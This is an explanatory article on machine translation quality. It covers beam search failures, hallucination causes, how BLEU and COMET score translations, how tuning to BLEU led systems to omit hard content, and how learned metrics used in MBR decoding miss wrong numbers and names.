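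Developers usually correct for length by dividing the logarithm of a translation's probability by its number of words. On a subset of the test, exact search with this correction scored 36.4 BLEU, compared with 37.0 for ordinary beam search. Stahlberg and Byrne conclude that the correction fixes the length of the translations but not the model. However, the difference in scores is small, and beam search with the same correction scored 36.3, so most of the damage from exact search in this test seems to have come from length.

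Brown and colleagues had foreseen the problem in 1990. They distinguished search errors, where the program misses the most probable sentence, from errors in the model itself. They warned that a better search might only find a more probable sentence that is also wrong.

A model's probability is thus a proxy for translation quality, and optimizing it harder by widening the beam helps only up to a point. Moving from greedy decoding to a beam of ten improved translations, but wider beams made them worse. Koehn and Knowles found the same pattern in eight language pairs. The best beam size ranged from 4 for Czech–English to about 30 for English–Romanian, and quality fell at larger sizes, mainly because the translations became shorter.

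### Is the model or the decoding rule at fault?

Stahlberg and Byrne interpret the empty outputs as a failure of the model to account for adequacy. In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) put more of the blame on the rule of choosing the most probable output (the mode). In the example above, the empty output is the most probable result, but a system that drew outputs at random according to their probabilities would produce some text 999 times out of 1,000.

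To see what their models usually produce, Eikema and Aziz sampled 1,000 translations of each test sentence, in both directions between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala. On text like the training data, 7.2% to 29.1% of sentences had at least one empty translation, depending on the language pair. For those sentences, an average of only 1.2 of the 1,000 samples were empty. The samples were also about as long as human translations and used words in similar proportions, while beam search usually produced shorter text.

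The probability was spread over many translations. On English–German news, the distinct translations among the 1,000 draws together accounted for less than a tenth of the total probability, on average. For about half of the sentences, the beam search output did not appear among the draws. The most probable translation that beam search finds can therefore still be very unlikely. Eikema and Aziz recommend choosing the output that most resembles the other likely ones, as MBR decoding does.

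Their evidence shows that a short mode need not mean that the whole model is biased toward short text, but it doesn't establish that the model is faithful, because word counts and sentence lengths can match human translations even when the meaning is wrong. Single random translations from English to German scored only 20.5 on METEOR, a metric that compares words with a reference, against 34.9 for beam search, so the model gives much of its probability to poor translations. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) agrees that the mode is a bad choice but argues that researchers should also ask what makes it bad.

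### Translations unrelated to the source

The most extreme departures are hallucinations that have almost nothing to do with the source. The main studies date from 2017 to 2021 and used systems much smaller than today's, so the hallucination rates they found are a poor guide to current products. Their findings about causes are still useful.

Unfamiliar text is one cause. Koehn and Knowles trained neural and statistical German–English systems on five kinds of text and tested each system on all five. The table shows how well the systems translated film subtitles and gives their translations of "Schaue um dich herum" ("Look around you").

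| Training text | BLEU, neural | BLEU, statistical | Neural output | Statistical output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtitles | 25.9 | 22.1 | Look around you. | Look around you. |
| Law | 2.8 | 6.0 | Sughum gravecorn. | In order to implement dich Schaue. |
| Medical | 1.4 | 5.8 | (title of a work programme for 2002) | Schaue by dich around. |
| IT | 3.9 | 4.7 | Switches to paused. | To Schaue by itself. |
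| Koran | 1.0 | 5.5 | Take heed of your own souls. | And you see. |

Most of the neural outputs would look normal in the kind of text the system was trained on. The network had learned to write software messages or scripture, and it continued to do so when the source provided little it could use. Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019) confirmed in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation* that, on unfamiliar kinds of text, neural systems were mostly fluent but not adequate, while statistical systems mostly had the opposite problem.

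Too little training data had a similar effect. Koehn and Knowles trained neural and statistical English–Spanish systems on increasingly large portions of a 386-million-word collection. With about 0.4 million words, the neural system turned a headline about a Republican strategy against Obama's re-election into a Spanish phrase about a coordinating body and self-determination. It scored 1.6 BLEU, while the statistical system scored 16.4. With all the data, the neural system scored higher, 31.1 to 28.4.

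Hallucinations can also occur on familiar text. In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018) inserted one extra token into sentences that a system had translated acceptably, and counted a hallucination if the new translation shared almost no words with the old one. According to the blog post *Hallucination*, which summarizes the paper, their main German–English system hallucinated on 73% of test sentences with greedy decoding and 48% with beam search. A small version of the Transformer, the newer design on which most current systems build, did so on 15%. The researchers tried many insertions, so these figures show the share of sentences for which at least one insertion caused a hallucination, not how often users would see one.

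Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, suspected that some sentences are so fragile because the network memorized their translations instead of learning how to produce them. To measure memorization, they trained ten German–English systems on different random portions of 160,000 sentence pairs. A pair counted as memorized if systems that had trained on it translated it much better than systems that had not. They then inserted common words, one at a time, at the start of each source sentence. This caused hallucinations for 51 of the 100 most memorized sentences, but for only one of 100 others. The result depends partly on how one scores memorization. These counts used chrF, but when only an exact match with the reference counted as a correct translation, they were 8 and 4.

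Translation data collected from the web includes pairs in which one sentence is not a translation of the other. In their second experiment, Raunak and colleagues added 21,000 such pairs to the training data in different patterns, then checked translations of 21 sentences by hand.

In one pattern, thousands of different German sentences in the training data shared a few unrelated English translations. The system trained on this data hallucinated on nine of the 21 test sentences, and eight of its outputs exactly copied English sentences from the training data. It translated a remark about an unpleasant situation as "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this". The German test sentences had not appeared in training, so the network had not simply learned a wrong translation for each.

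In another pattern, a few German sentences each had a thousand different unrelated translations. The system trained on this pattern produced repetitive text about "the us" and "the past" for 16 of the 21 sentences. Raunak and colleagues call this an oscillatory hallucination. They call fluent but unrelated text a detached hallucination, and only this type is likely to fool a reader.

These faults had little effect on BLEU. On the ordinary test set, the system trained without bad pairs scored 33.65, the one that copied unrelated sentences scored 33.26, and the repetitive one scored 34.03. A developer who looked only at the average score would have had little reason to reject the copying system and would have preferred the repetitive one.

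Hallucinations can also spread from one system to the next, since developers often train new systems on the output of old ones. An automatic check by Raunak and colleagues flagged 41 suspicious pairs in the original training data. It flagged 120 when the system trained without bad pairs translated the same German sentences, and 688 when the system that copied unrelated sentences translated them.

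Yan, Meng and Zhou (2022), in *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations*, found that hallucinations often occur together with weaknesses in the parts of the network that process the source. These are the encoder, which turns the source into numbers, and cross-attention, through which the rest of the network uses those numbers.

Neural systems can omit smaller amounts of source content even without unusual text or faulty data. Koehn and Knowles compared a neural and a statistical German–English system that had the same BLEU score on news. Of 64,379 source words, the neural system left an estimated 5.9% untranslated and the statistical system 3.5%. The neural system used greedy decoding, so wide beams cannot explain the difference.

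### How large language models fail now

Large language models also generate text one token at a time, with the source text as part of the prompt. They were trained on far more text than the systems above, and complete nonsense is no longer their typical failure on common languages. They still mistranslate phrases, omit content and make small additions.

*Hy-MT3*, by the Tencent Hunyuan Team, analyzes errors made by the team's new model and its predecessor, Hy-MT2. The automatic judge combined two language models. The figures are shares of each model's 5,000 translations, and one translation can have several kinds of error.

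| Problem | Hy-MT2 | Hy-MT3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | 56.0% | 31.8% |
| Wrong or inconsistent terminology | 28.3% | 17.9% |
| Omission or addition | 21.2% | 5.5% |
| Failure to follow instructions | 16.5% | 9.8% |
| Overall score below 60 out of 100 | 7.4% | 2.2% |

The judge is fallible. When comparing two translations of the same text, it matched a standard set by experts in 59.9% of cases, though the average human annotator matched it in only 54.7%.

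The improvement needs more caution than the error rates. Tencent wanted an evaluation method to both guide the development of its models and measure their progress. If the developers used this judge to make decisions about Hy-MT3, some of the gain may reflect a better fit to the judge. The team did not have people check the same 5,000 translations.

The errors in the report's examples look ordinary. A Chinese headline said that Xia Yuyu, whose name contains the characters for "summer" and "rain", had moved 1.4 billion people. Hy-MT2's translation was that "the summer rains" had touched people's hearts and that 1.4 billion were "moved to tears". The first error comes from translating the name too literally, character by character. The Chinese does not mention tears, but "moved to tears" is a common English phrase, so the model may have added them because of its training on English text.

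Other errors change the strength of a claim. An English advertisement said that a product "unites the powerful pairing" of creatine and magnesium. In Hy-MT2's Chinese version, creatine has "outstanding efficacy", the product combines the two "perfectly", and the word "creatine" is left in English. In a sports headline, the model omitted that a hockey match was a rough exhibition game and added that the victory was narrow. Tencent reports that the older model sometimes continued an unfinished source text on its own, and that the new one no longer does.

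Reasoning before answering seems to help. On the same 5,000 texts, the general-purpose model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 90.2 without reasoning and 93.5 with it. These scores combine all kinds of error, so it is unclear how much of the gain was in faithfulness.

Models still produce some off-target output, a term that usually means text in the wrong language. In a human evaluation of video game translations, where players would notice these errors immediately, the rate was 0.24% for Hy-MT3, 0.38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.58% for GPT-5.5 and 2.81% for the smaller Qwen3.6-35B.

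## What did systems tuned to BLEU learn?

For most of the past two decades, developers have tuned translation systems to BLEU, a metric that researchers at IBM introduced in 2002. Tuning to BLEU greatly improved translations, but some systems also learned to skip words that were hard to translate. It also favoured output that copied the literal style of the references.

### How BLEU computes a score

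BLEU counts n-grams, which are sequences of n neighbouring words. For each length from one to four words, it calculates a precision, which is the fraction of the translation's n-grams that also occur in the reference. A rule called clipping lets an n-gram match only as many times as it occurs in the reference, so a translation that consists of "the" nine times gets only two matches if the reference contains "the" twice.

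The score is the geometric mean of the four precisions, multiplied by a brevity penalty (BP):

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Without the brevity penalty (BP), a system could get high precisions by outputting only the few words most likely to match the reference. If the translation has c words and the reference has r, BP is 1 when c is greater than r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise. Researchers usually multiply the final BLEU score by 100.

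The table shows the formula applied to the medicine leaflet, with capital letters and full stops ignored. The nine-word reference is "The patient must not take the tablets with alcohol".

| Translation | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient must take the tablets with alcohol. | 8/8 | 6/7 | 4/6 | 2/5 | 0.88 | 61 |
| The patient must not take tablets with alcohol. | 8/8 | 6/7 | 4/6 | 2/5 | 0.88 | 61 |
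| The patient must the tablets not with alcohol take. | 9/9 | 4/8 | 1/7 | 0/6 | 1 | 0 |
| Alcohol is forbidden while taking this medication. | 1/7 | 0/6 | 0/5 | 0/4 | 0.75 | 0 |

The first translation omits "not", which reverses the instruction, and the second omits a "the", which is harmless. They get the same score because BLEU gives every word equal weight. The last translation is fluent and faithful but scores zero because it shares only the word "alcohol" with the reference.

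BLEU's designers intended single-word matches to measure adequacy and longer matches to measure fluency. In this example, the version without "not" has perfect single-word precision, because precision measures only how many of the translation's words appear in the reference, so missing words don't reduce it. The omission lowers the score only by breaking up longer sequences and shortening the sentence.

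The zeros occur partly because the sentences were scored individually. Developers normally add up the counts over a whole test set before computing the precisions, and then some four-word sequences almost always match. To score single sentences, they smooth the counts, for example by adding one to the top and bottom of each fraction. With this smoothing, the version without "not" scores 66 and the faithful paraphrase 14. Additional references also help paraphrases, because a match with any of them counts, but many test sets have only one reference.

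### Tuning to BLEU directly

Statistical systems scored each candidate translation with a weighted sum of features, such as the logarithms of its language-model and translation-model probabilities. *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, 2003) introduced the standard way to choose the weights for a particular metric. *The Best Lexical Metric for Phrase-Based Statistical MT System Optimization* (Cer, Manning and Jurafsky, 2010) describes how this method works.

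Suppose a sentence has two candidate translations. The literal one scores −2 from the translation model and −6 from the language model, while the smoother one scores −5 and −2. If the translation model has a weight of 1 and the language model a weight of w, the totals are −2 − 6w and −5 − 2w, so the smoother candidate wins whenever w is above 0.75. The system's output, and therefore its BLEU score, can change only at values of w like this one, where two candidates tie. A program can find all these values for a set of sentences, test one value of w in each interval between them, and keep the one that gives the highest BLEU score. It then does the same for the other weights and generates new candidates with the new weights.

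In practice, then, developers let BLEU set the balance between fluency and faithfulness.

Neural networks have far too many parameters for this kind of search. *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2015) instead had the network sample up to 100 translations of each training sentence and scored them with a smoothed version of BLEU. Training then adjusted the network to raise its expected score, the average of the candidates' scores weighted by their probabilities. In the paper's example, three candidates score 1.0, 0.5 and 0.3. With probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the expected score is 0.50. If training changes the probabilities to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, it rises to 0.83.

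Training on BLEU also improved the translations by other measures. On Chinese–English development data, BLEU rose from 30.5 to 36.7. The number of edits needed to turn the output into a reference, a measure called TER, fell from 60.9 to 53.5 per 100 words, although the system had not been trained on TER. Two people compared 100 translations without knowing which system had produced them. One preferred the BLEU-trained system in 54% of cases and the original in 22%, and the other preferred the BLEU-trained system in 53% and the original in 25%. In one sentence, the original system omitted two Senate foreign policy assistants from a delegation, and the BLEU-trained system included them. The gains were smaller for English–French and English–German, at about 1.5 BLEU points each. Shen and colleagues suggest this may be because those data had one reference per sentence, while the Chinese data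 had four, and because English is more like French and German than Chinese.

Optimizing BLEU does not necessarily make translations less faithful. A system that leaves out half a sentence or repeats itself can raise its score a lot by matching the reference more closely, and most of what it learns improves its translations.

### Tuning by publication

Researchers also tuned to BLEU indirectly, because a method that raised the score was easier to publish and others then built on it. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) examined 769 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences between 2010 and 2020. Of these, 98.8% reported BLEU scores, and 74.3% relied on BLEU alone to show translation quality, with no other metric or human evaluation. For 2019 and 2020, that second share was 82.1%. Over the same decade researchers proposed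 at least 108 new metrics, but nobody used most of them again in translation papers at these conferences. Reviewers were part of the reason. One wrote of being "rather suspicious" of a paper that reported METEOR scores but not BLEU.

The gains in such papers were often too small to mean much. When Marie and colleagues changed only how they split words and handled punctuation and capital letters in the output of one Chinese–English system, its BLEU score ranged from 36.6 to 39.5. In 2019 and 2020, nearly 40% of papers compared their scores with ones copied from earlier papers, often without confirming that the scores were comparable, so a difference in how punctuation was handled could be mistaken for an improvement in translation.

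A higher BLEU score may not mean a better system, even when the scores are calculated identically. In WMT's 2020 Japanese–English competition, one system beat another by 1.1 BLEU points, a statistically significant difference. But the other system scored slightly higher on chrF, and human judges ranked it first.

Many researchers treated a gain of two BLEU points as noticeable to people. Data from WMT's 2024 competition suggest that the gain needed for people to notice varies widely by language. The table shows how large a difference in BLEU had to be for 80% confidence in two things: that the difference was statistically significant, and that professional translators' error annotations also differed significantly.

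| Difference in BLEU needed for | English–German | English–Spanish | Japanese–Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| A significant BLEU difference | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| A significant human difference | 5.4 | 11 | 1.4 |

A significance test on BLEU shows that the gap is probably not due to the chance selection of test sentences. It doesn't show that BLEU measures the right thing, which is why the second row can be so much higher than the first. The figures in the second row are rough, especially for English–Spanish, where predictions for systems left out of the calculation were very unreliable.

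Because researchers tended to publish whatever raised BLEU, the field probably also lost some good ideas. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) suggests revisiting work that had failed to raise the score, including attempts to help systems choose the right sense of an ambiguous word. Choosing the wrong sense can ruin a sentence, but correcting it may change only one or two words, so BLEU is poorly suited to detecting the improvement.

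### Different translations with the same score

Callison-Burch and colleagues asked how different two translations could be and still get the same score. BLEU counts the word sequences a translation shares with the reference but ignores where they occur. Cutting a translation between each pair of neighbouring words that doesn't match the reference and rearranging the pieces therefore loses no matches. "The patient must take the tablets with alcohol" has one such pair, "must take", so "Take the tablets with alcohol the patient must" also scores 61.

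The number of arrangements grows very quickly with the number of pieces. A translation with k words and b matching pairs has k − b pieces, which can be arranged in (k − b)! ways. A real translation with 18 words and punctuation marks and 10 matching pairs had 8!, or 40,320, possible arrangements. Some longer sentences had more than 10⁷³.

Systems were unlikely to produce most of these reorderings, because their language models strongly favoured grammatical word order. The number of possible reorderings also shrinks as translations get closer to the reference. A more practical problem is that words that don't match the reference can be anything. Callison-Burch and colleagues point out that "when" and "taken" in their example could become "black" and "helicopters" without lowering the BLEU score, and a language model would not always prevent a substitution that fits the sentence.

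They also found large errors in practice. In a 2005 evaluation of Arabic–English translation run by the US standards agency NIST, human judges gave first place to an entry that BLEU had ranked sixth. In one sentence, that entry wrote that the Iranian minister Kharrazi "will not attend" a conference, where the reference had "would boycott". The system that BLEU ranked second produced a garbled version that never made clear he was staying away, but it had about as many matches. Judges gave the garbled version 3 and 2 out of 5 for adequacy, and the better one 5 and 4.

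For the entry that BLEU underrated, English speakers who knew no Arabic had chosen among machine translations of each phrase and edited the result. The other six entries in the analysis were statistical systems of the same type, most of them tuned to BLEU. BLEU accounted for 87% of the variation in adequacy scores among those six, but only 14% when the edited entry was included. One outlier among seven entries is weak evidence, so Callison-Burch and colleagues ran a second test with Systran, which used hand-written rules. They compared it with a statistical system that they had trained on a small fraction of the available data, so that its BLEU score was only slightly higher than Systran's. Three judges rated 300 sentences from each system, and Systran's quality was far better than would be expected from its BLEU score.

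Callison-Burch and colleagues concluded that BLEU is suitable for comparing similar systems, tracking changes to a single system, and tuning weights until a better metric is available. They advised against using it to compare systems of different types.

### Leaving out the difficult parts

Two years later, *Decomposability of Translation Metrics for Improved Evaluation and Efficient Algorithms* (Chiang, DeNeefe and colleagues, 2008) showed that BLEU could also mislead developers who compared versions of the same system. When Chiang and colleagues gave a Chinese–English system the option of translating a word as nothing, and used BLEU tuning to set how readily it did so, the BLEU score rose significantly.

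Some of the deletions were good. The new version left out Chinese grammatical words that have no English counterpart, and it dropped "wheat georgia", the original system's mistranslation of part of the name Magsaysay. Other deletions removed content that the original system had translated well. The new version translated a headline about urban construction becoming a new hotspot for foreign investment in Qinghai as "become new foreign investment hotspot", omitting both urban construction and Qinghai. Chiang and colleagues describe another deletion as a sacrifice of adequacy for fluency.

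One version of the system, built to test whether BLEU was rewarding deletion unfairly, could delete only whole sentences. Removing a sentence cannot make the remaining ones read better, because the system translated each sentence independently. This version deleted 8% to 10% of its input, and its BLEU score was not significantly lower than the original system's.

The brevity penalty failed to prevent this because BLEU applies it to the total length of the test set. If two references have ten words each, a system can write fifteen words for the easy sentence and five for the hard one without penalty. It can therefore write more where a match with the reference is likely and less where it isn't. The same weakness produced an odd result with a mixture of news and blogs. Separate systems for each type of text scored higher than a single general system on both types, but the general system scored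 one point higher on the two combined because it happened to distribute its words in a way that suited the formula.

Chiang and colleagues then changed the penalty so that extra words in one sentence could no longer make up for missing words in another. When they retuned the system, it deleted fewer words and almost no sentences. METEOR would also have exposed the problem, since it gave lower scores to both deleting systems. The deletions were a case of metric gaming, because omitting difficult material was one way to raise the BLEU score during tuning.

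### Copying the style of the references

BLEU can also reward a style. In Riley's experiment it favoured translationese, partly because the references were themselves translations.

Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, put part of the blame on the references. They asked linguists to paraphrase English–German references, keeping the meaning but moving the wording away from the structure of the English. BLEU agreed better with human judges when it used the paraphrases. In *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation* (2020), Freitag, Foster and colleagues developed a system with paraphrased references. People rated its translations significantly higher than those of a system developed with ordinary references. However, it scored about five points lower on the ordinary BLEU test, so a team following the usual practice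 of choosing systems by that score would have rejected it.

When the references are literal, tuning to BLEU mainly makes translations less natural. In the deletion experiments, the translations lost meaning instead, because leaving out a phrase can make the rest easier to match.

### Why developers kept using it

BLEU takes very little computation once a reference exists, and anyone can check a score by hand, as in the table above. It also gives low scores to text unrelated to the reference. A well-written German sentence on another subject shares almost no four-word sequences with the reference, so its BLEU score is close to zero, while COMET scores such sentences well above zero. BLEU is better at exposing this problem when most of the output is bad. Raunak and colleagues found that a few hallucinated sentences barely change the BLEU score of a large test set.

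BLEU also did well as a tuning target. Cer and colleagues tuned the same statistical systems to a range of metrics and asked online workers which translations of 200 sentences were easier to read and closer in meaning to a reference. For Chinese–English, workers preferred the BLEU-tuned system to one tuned to TERp, an extension of TER, in 57.5% of cases. For Arabic–English, they showed no real preference between those two, but in 62% of cases they preferred the BLEU-tuned system to one tuned to a version of METEOR adjusted to match human rankings.

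Earlier studies had found that TERp and METEOR agreed better with human judgments than BLEU did. A metric can therefore be better at judging finished translations but worse as a target for tuning. One reason is that tuning exaggerates a metric's biases. METEOR's standard settings give higher scores to longer translations, and the output of the Chinese–English system tuned to it needed 84.7 edits per 100 reference words, compared with 76.8 for the BLEU-tuned system.

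Support for BLEU as a measure of translation quality comes from studies such as Coughlin (2003), which compared metric scores with 124 human evaluations and found that BLEU followed them closely when there was enough text. But Coughlin also suggested that people without enough context or knowledge of the subject may fall back on something like matching word sequences. If so, part of the agreement arises because the evaluators were doing roughly what BLEU does, which makes it weaker evidence that BLEU measures meaning.

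### Literal translation after BLEU

Replacing BLEU with a neural metric does not necessarily remove the preference for literal wording. *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations* (Qiu, Wu et al., 2026) tested the neural metrics CometKiwi, XCOMET (a newer relative of COMET) and BERTScore (which compares words by their learned representations) on 1,444 English translations of Chinese social media posts. In one post, the writer asked how much something cost, using the word for "metre" as slang for money. XCOMET gave a score of 0.880 to a translation that turned this into a question about how many metres the person had bought.

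The table compares average scores for translations without errors and for those with severe errors. Human scores run from 0 to 3.

| Score | No errors | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 2.326 | 0.287 |
| CometKiwi | 0.532 | 0.569 |
| XCOMET | 0.568 | 0.743 |
| BERTScore | 0.573 | 0.622 |

All three metrics gave higher average scores to the worst translations. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to literal translations, which stay close to the source's words but miss what the slang means. That is plausible, but they did not test it by comparing literal and free translations of equal quality. The reversal is also less complete than it appears in the table, since CometKiwi still had a weak positive correlation (0.212) with human scores across the whole set.

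They did not test BLEU, which might have avoided this particular mistake. But BLEU could not have distinguished the question about metres from a good translation such as "What was the price?". Both would score zero against the reference "How much did this cost?" because neither shares a pair of neighbouring words with it.

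## What goes wrong when a learned metric picks the translation?

Developers also use learned metrics inside translation systems, to choose which of several candidate translations readers see. This often produces better translations, but if the metric doesn't detect some kind of error, the system can choose a candidate that contains it.

### How COMET turns three texts into a score

COMET (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) first passes the source, the translation and the reference separately through an encoder, a network already trained on large amounts of text in many languages. The encoder represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and COMET averages each text's token vectors into one. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors, even if they share no words.

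COMET then combines the vectors for the source (s), the translation (h) and the reference (r) into one longer list:

[h; r; h ⊙ s; h ⊙ r; |h − s|; |h − r|]

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors element by element, and the bars mean taking the absolute value of each difference. If h began with 0.2 and 0.9 and r with 0.3 and 0.1, the first two differences would be 0.1 and 0.8, a large disagreement in the second position. A small network converts the whole list into a score. Training adjusts this network and the encoder to minimize the squared difference between the scores and human ratings. The training objective doesn't specify that a wrong dose matters more than an unusual synonym, so COMET can learn this only from the ratings.

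The list doesn't include the source vector by itself. When Rei and colleagues added it to one version, agreement with human ratings improved for only 8 of 18 language pairs, and by a negligible amount. They left it out because they expected the reference to carry the most important information. COMET still uses the source, though. When Gain and colleagues replaced the sources with unrelated ones, the score fell for 98% of their examples.

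COMET replaced BLEU because it agreed better with human ratings, particularly of single sentences. Rei and colleagues tested both metrics on pairs of translations of the same sentence that people had rated very differently. A version of COMET trained on error annotations scored the better-rated translation higher in about 70% of English–German pairs, compared with 62% for BLEU, and in 77% of English–Czech pairs, compared with 68%. In *To Ship or Not to Ship*, Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021) then compared metrics on a large collection of human judgments. COMET did best, and they saw no drawbacks to learned metrics in any language or subject area they examined. However, they tested the metrics on finished translations, not on choosing among candidates.

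### Two ways to let a metric choose

The simpler method is QE reranking, in which a quality estimation metric scores each candidate against the source and the system outputs the highest scorer. Developers cannot use a reference-based metric such as COMET this way, because a sentence that still needs translating has no reference. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding avoids the problem by using the candidates as references for each other:

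1. Sample N candidate translations from the system.
2. Score each candidate N times, with a different candidate as the reference each time.
3. Average each candidate's scores and output the candidate with the highest average.

If x is the source, C is the set of candidates and u is the metric, MBR decoding outputs the candidate h that maximizes

(1/N) × Σ u(x, h, r), summed over every r in C.

QE reranking outputs the candidate h that maximizes q(x, h), where q is a quality estimation metric. With 1,000 candidates, QE reranking needs 1,000 scores per sentence. MBR decoding needs a million, although developers can reduce that number by using only some of the candidates as references.

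MBR decoding assumes that the samples resemble the translations people would write. If they do, a candidate similar to most of them is probably a good translation, and one with an unusual error will score poorly because the others lack it. This protection depends on the metric giving the error enough weight. Suppose a system generates four translations of "Nehmen Sie täglich 15 mg ein" ("Take 15 mg daily"), one with the wrong dose. The table gives invented similarity scores out of 100. It leaves out each candidate's comparison with itself, which would add the same amount to every total.

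| Candidate | with A | with B | with C | with D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Take 15 mg every day. | – | 90 | 86 | 84 | 86.7 |
| B. Take 50 mg daily. | 90 | – | 88 | 86 | 88.0 |
| C. Take 15 mg on a daily basis. | 86 | 88 | – | 80 | 84.7 |
| D. You should take 15 mg daily. | 84 | 86 | 80 | – | 83.3 |

This metric subtracts two points when the doses differ and more when the wording differs. B wins because its wording is closest to that of the other candidates, even though they all give a different dose. If the metric subtracted 20 points for a different dose, B's average would fall to 70.0 and A would win with 80.7. In this example, B wins whenever the dose penalty is below four points.

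### Wrong numbers and names

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, found that COMET made this kind of mistake. They trained German–English and English–German systems, sampled 100 translations for each of about 1,000 news sentences per direction, and used different metrics to choose among the same samples. For a source sentence about a musician who had left a band in 1970, COMET chose a translation that gave the year as 1980.

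After a program flagged mismatched numbers, they counted the wrong ones by hand in both translation directions. For people's names, they measured how well the output matched a reference translation, with 100 as a perfect match. A second human translation scored only 73.7 into English and 77.7 into German, because the automatic check sometimes marks correct names as wrong.

| Method of choosing | Wrong numbers | Name match, into English | Name match, into German |
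|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | not counted by hand | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| MBR with BLEU | 4.4% | 65.1 | 62.5 |
| MBR with chrF++ (a variant of chrF) | 4.6% | 67.6 | 62.4 |
| MBR with COMET trained on direct assessment | 7.2% | 65.3 | 54.2 |
| MBR with COMET trained on MQM | 16.6% | 58.2 | 53.3 |

The version trained on expert error annotations (MQM) made more than twice as many number errors as the version trained on direct assessment, so more detailed human ratings did not solve the problem. The evidence about names is weaker, because the direct-assessment version did about as well as BLEU on them when translating into English.

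Amrhein and Sennrich next measured how much COMET penalizes each kind of error. They altered a number, a name or an ordinary noun in human translations, for example by deleting one character or replacing the whole item, and recorded how far the score fell. On average, it fell by 0.037 for a changed number, 0.068 for a changed name and 0.232 for a changed noun. Replacing one correct human translation with another typically moved the score up or down by 0.111, so an ordinary difference in wording could easily outweigh a wrong number.

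Comparing candidates with other samples made the weakness worse but did not cause it. The average penalties rose to 0.068 for numbers, 0.123 for names and 0.360 for nouns when two human references replaced the samples and beam search output replaced the human translations. Averaging token vectors cannot fully explain the weakness either, since COMET averages the vectors for nouns in the same way. Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that the encoder learns very similar vectors for different numbers and rare names before COMET's training begins.

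The researchers tried to make COMET more sensitive to wrong numbers and names by retraining it. They altered numbers and names in about 61,000 translations, lowered the ratings of those translations, and added them to COMET's original 640,000 training examples. The version trained with the largest reduction in ratings penalized several kinds of number and name errors more heavily than the same errors in nouns, but it still under-penalized a single wrong digit. When this version chose translations into English, an automatic check of whether their numbers matched the source gave a score of 92.7, compared with 90.3 for the original metric and 95.9 for beam search.

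The retrained versions correlated with human ratings of whole systems about as well as the original did, differing by no more than 0.006 on average. A developer comparing the metrics in the usual way would therefore have seen almost no sign that the original had a weakness or that retraining had partly fixed it. Ordinary beam search makes fewer number errors, so testing a metric on finished translations is less likely to reveal that it misses them.

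*REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026), a more recent benchmark, also examines names, but alters the references. The language model GPT-5.5 replaced names in human-edited references, so that a painting by Vicente Siso might become one by Pablo Picasso. Each metric then scored the same machine translation against the original and altered references. A metric that checks the source should give a lower score when the reference has the wrong name. The table shows how often each metric gave a higher score instead.

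| Metric | Higher score with the wrong name |
|---|---|
| chrF | 98% |
| BERTScore | 95% |
| UniTE (an older learned metric) | 65% |
| XCOMET | 27% |
| MetricX-24 | 23% |

Kim and colleagues' conclusion that none of their eight metrics detects the altered names is too strong. Three of the eight are quality estimation metrics, which never receive the reference, and the two newest reference-based metrics, XCOMET and MetricX-24, usually gave a lower score when the name was wrong. These two did worse on the references with the fewest altered names, at 38% and 30% respectively. This matters because 87% of real reference passages with a marked name error have only one.

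The chrF result also points to a problem with the test. Replacing a correct name in the reference with a wrong one should reduce the reference's overlap with a translation that has the correct name, yet chrF scores rose by an average of 43 points out of 100 with the altered references. Those references probably resembled the machine translations in other ways, perhaps because a language model had produced them. If so, the experiment shows that similar wording can outweigh a wrong name, as in the invented dosage example, but it doesn't isolate the weight a metric gives to names.

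Faulty references are common enough to matter. In WMT's 2024 expert evaluations, the best machine translation system beat the human references in all three language pairs. In the evaluations from 2022 to 2024, evaluators marked at least one error in 19% to 87% of reference passages, depending on the language pair. MBR decoding uses unchecked machine translations as its references.

### Which biases affect the choice

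Zouhar and colleagues describe nine problems with COMET, including the positive scores it gives to empty and unrelated text. A problem can change which candidate wins only if it favours one candidate over another, and not all nine do. For example, when the researchers trained a version without the lowest-rated quarter of the English–German data, its average English–German score rose from 0.770 to 0.790. Such a bias makes scores hard to compare across languages, but it doesn't change the winner if it raises the scores of all candidates for a sentence by the same amount.

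A learned metric can give a high score to a translation in the wrong language. When Zouhar and colleagues replaced a system's Russian translations with its Ukrainian translations of the same sentences, the COMET score fell only from 0.853 to 0.797. Chinese translations scored 0.536, above the 0.463 for fluent Russian sentences on unrelated subjects. COMET compares meanings across languages, which helps it use the source but also means that a translation can score well without being in the target language.

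Learned metrics also occasionally score empty output above a real system's translation. CometKiwi did this for 8 of 550 German sentences, and COMET for one of them. Zouhar and colleagues recommend setting the scores of blank and wrong-language output to zero, and using BLEU or chrF to catch similar failures. These checks are easy to run, but they wouldn't catch a wrong number in an otherwise good sentence.

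COMET can also learn to reward features unrelated to quality. WMT's translations received higher ratings in 2021 than in 2019, so Zouhar and colleagues trained a version of COMET with the year written at the start of each translation. Changing only the year on the test translations, from 2019 to 2021, raised their average score from 0.737 to 0.749. Real translations do not carry such labels, but the experiment suggests that a translation might score higher if it resembles a kind of text that usually gets high ratings.

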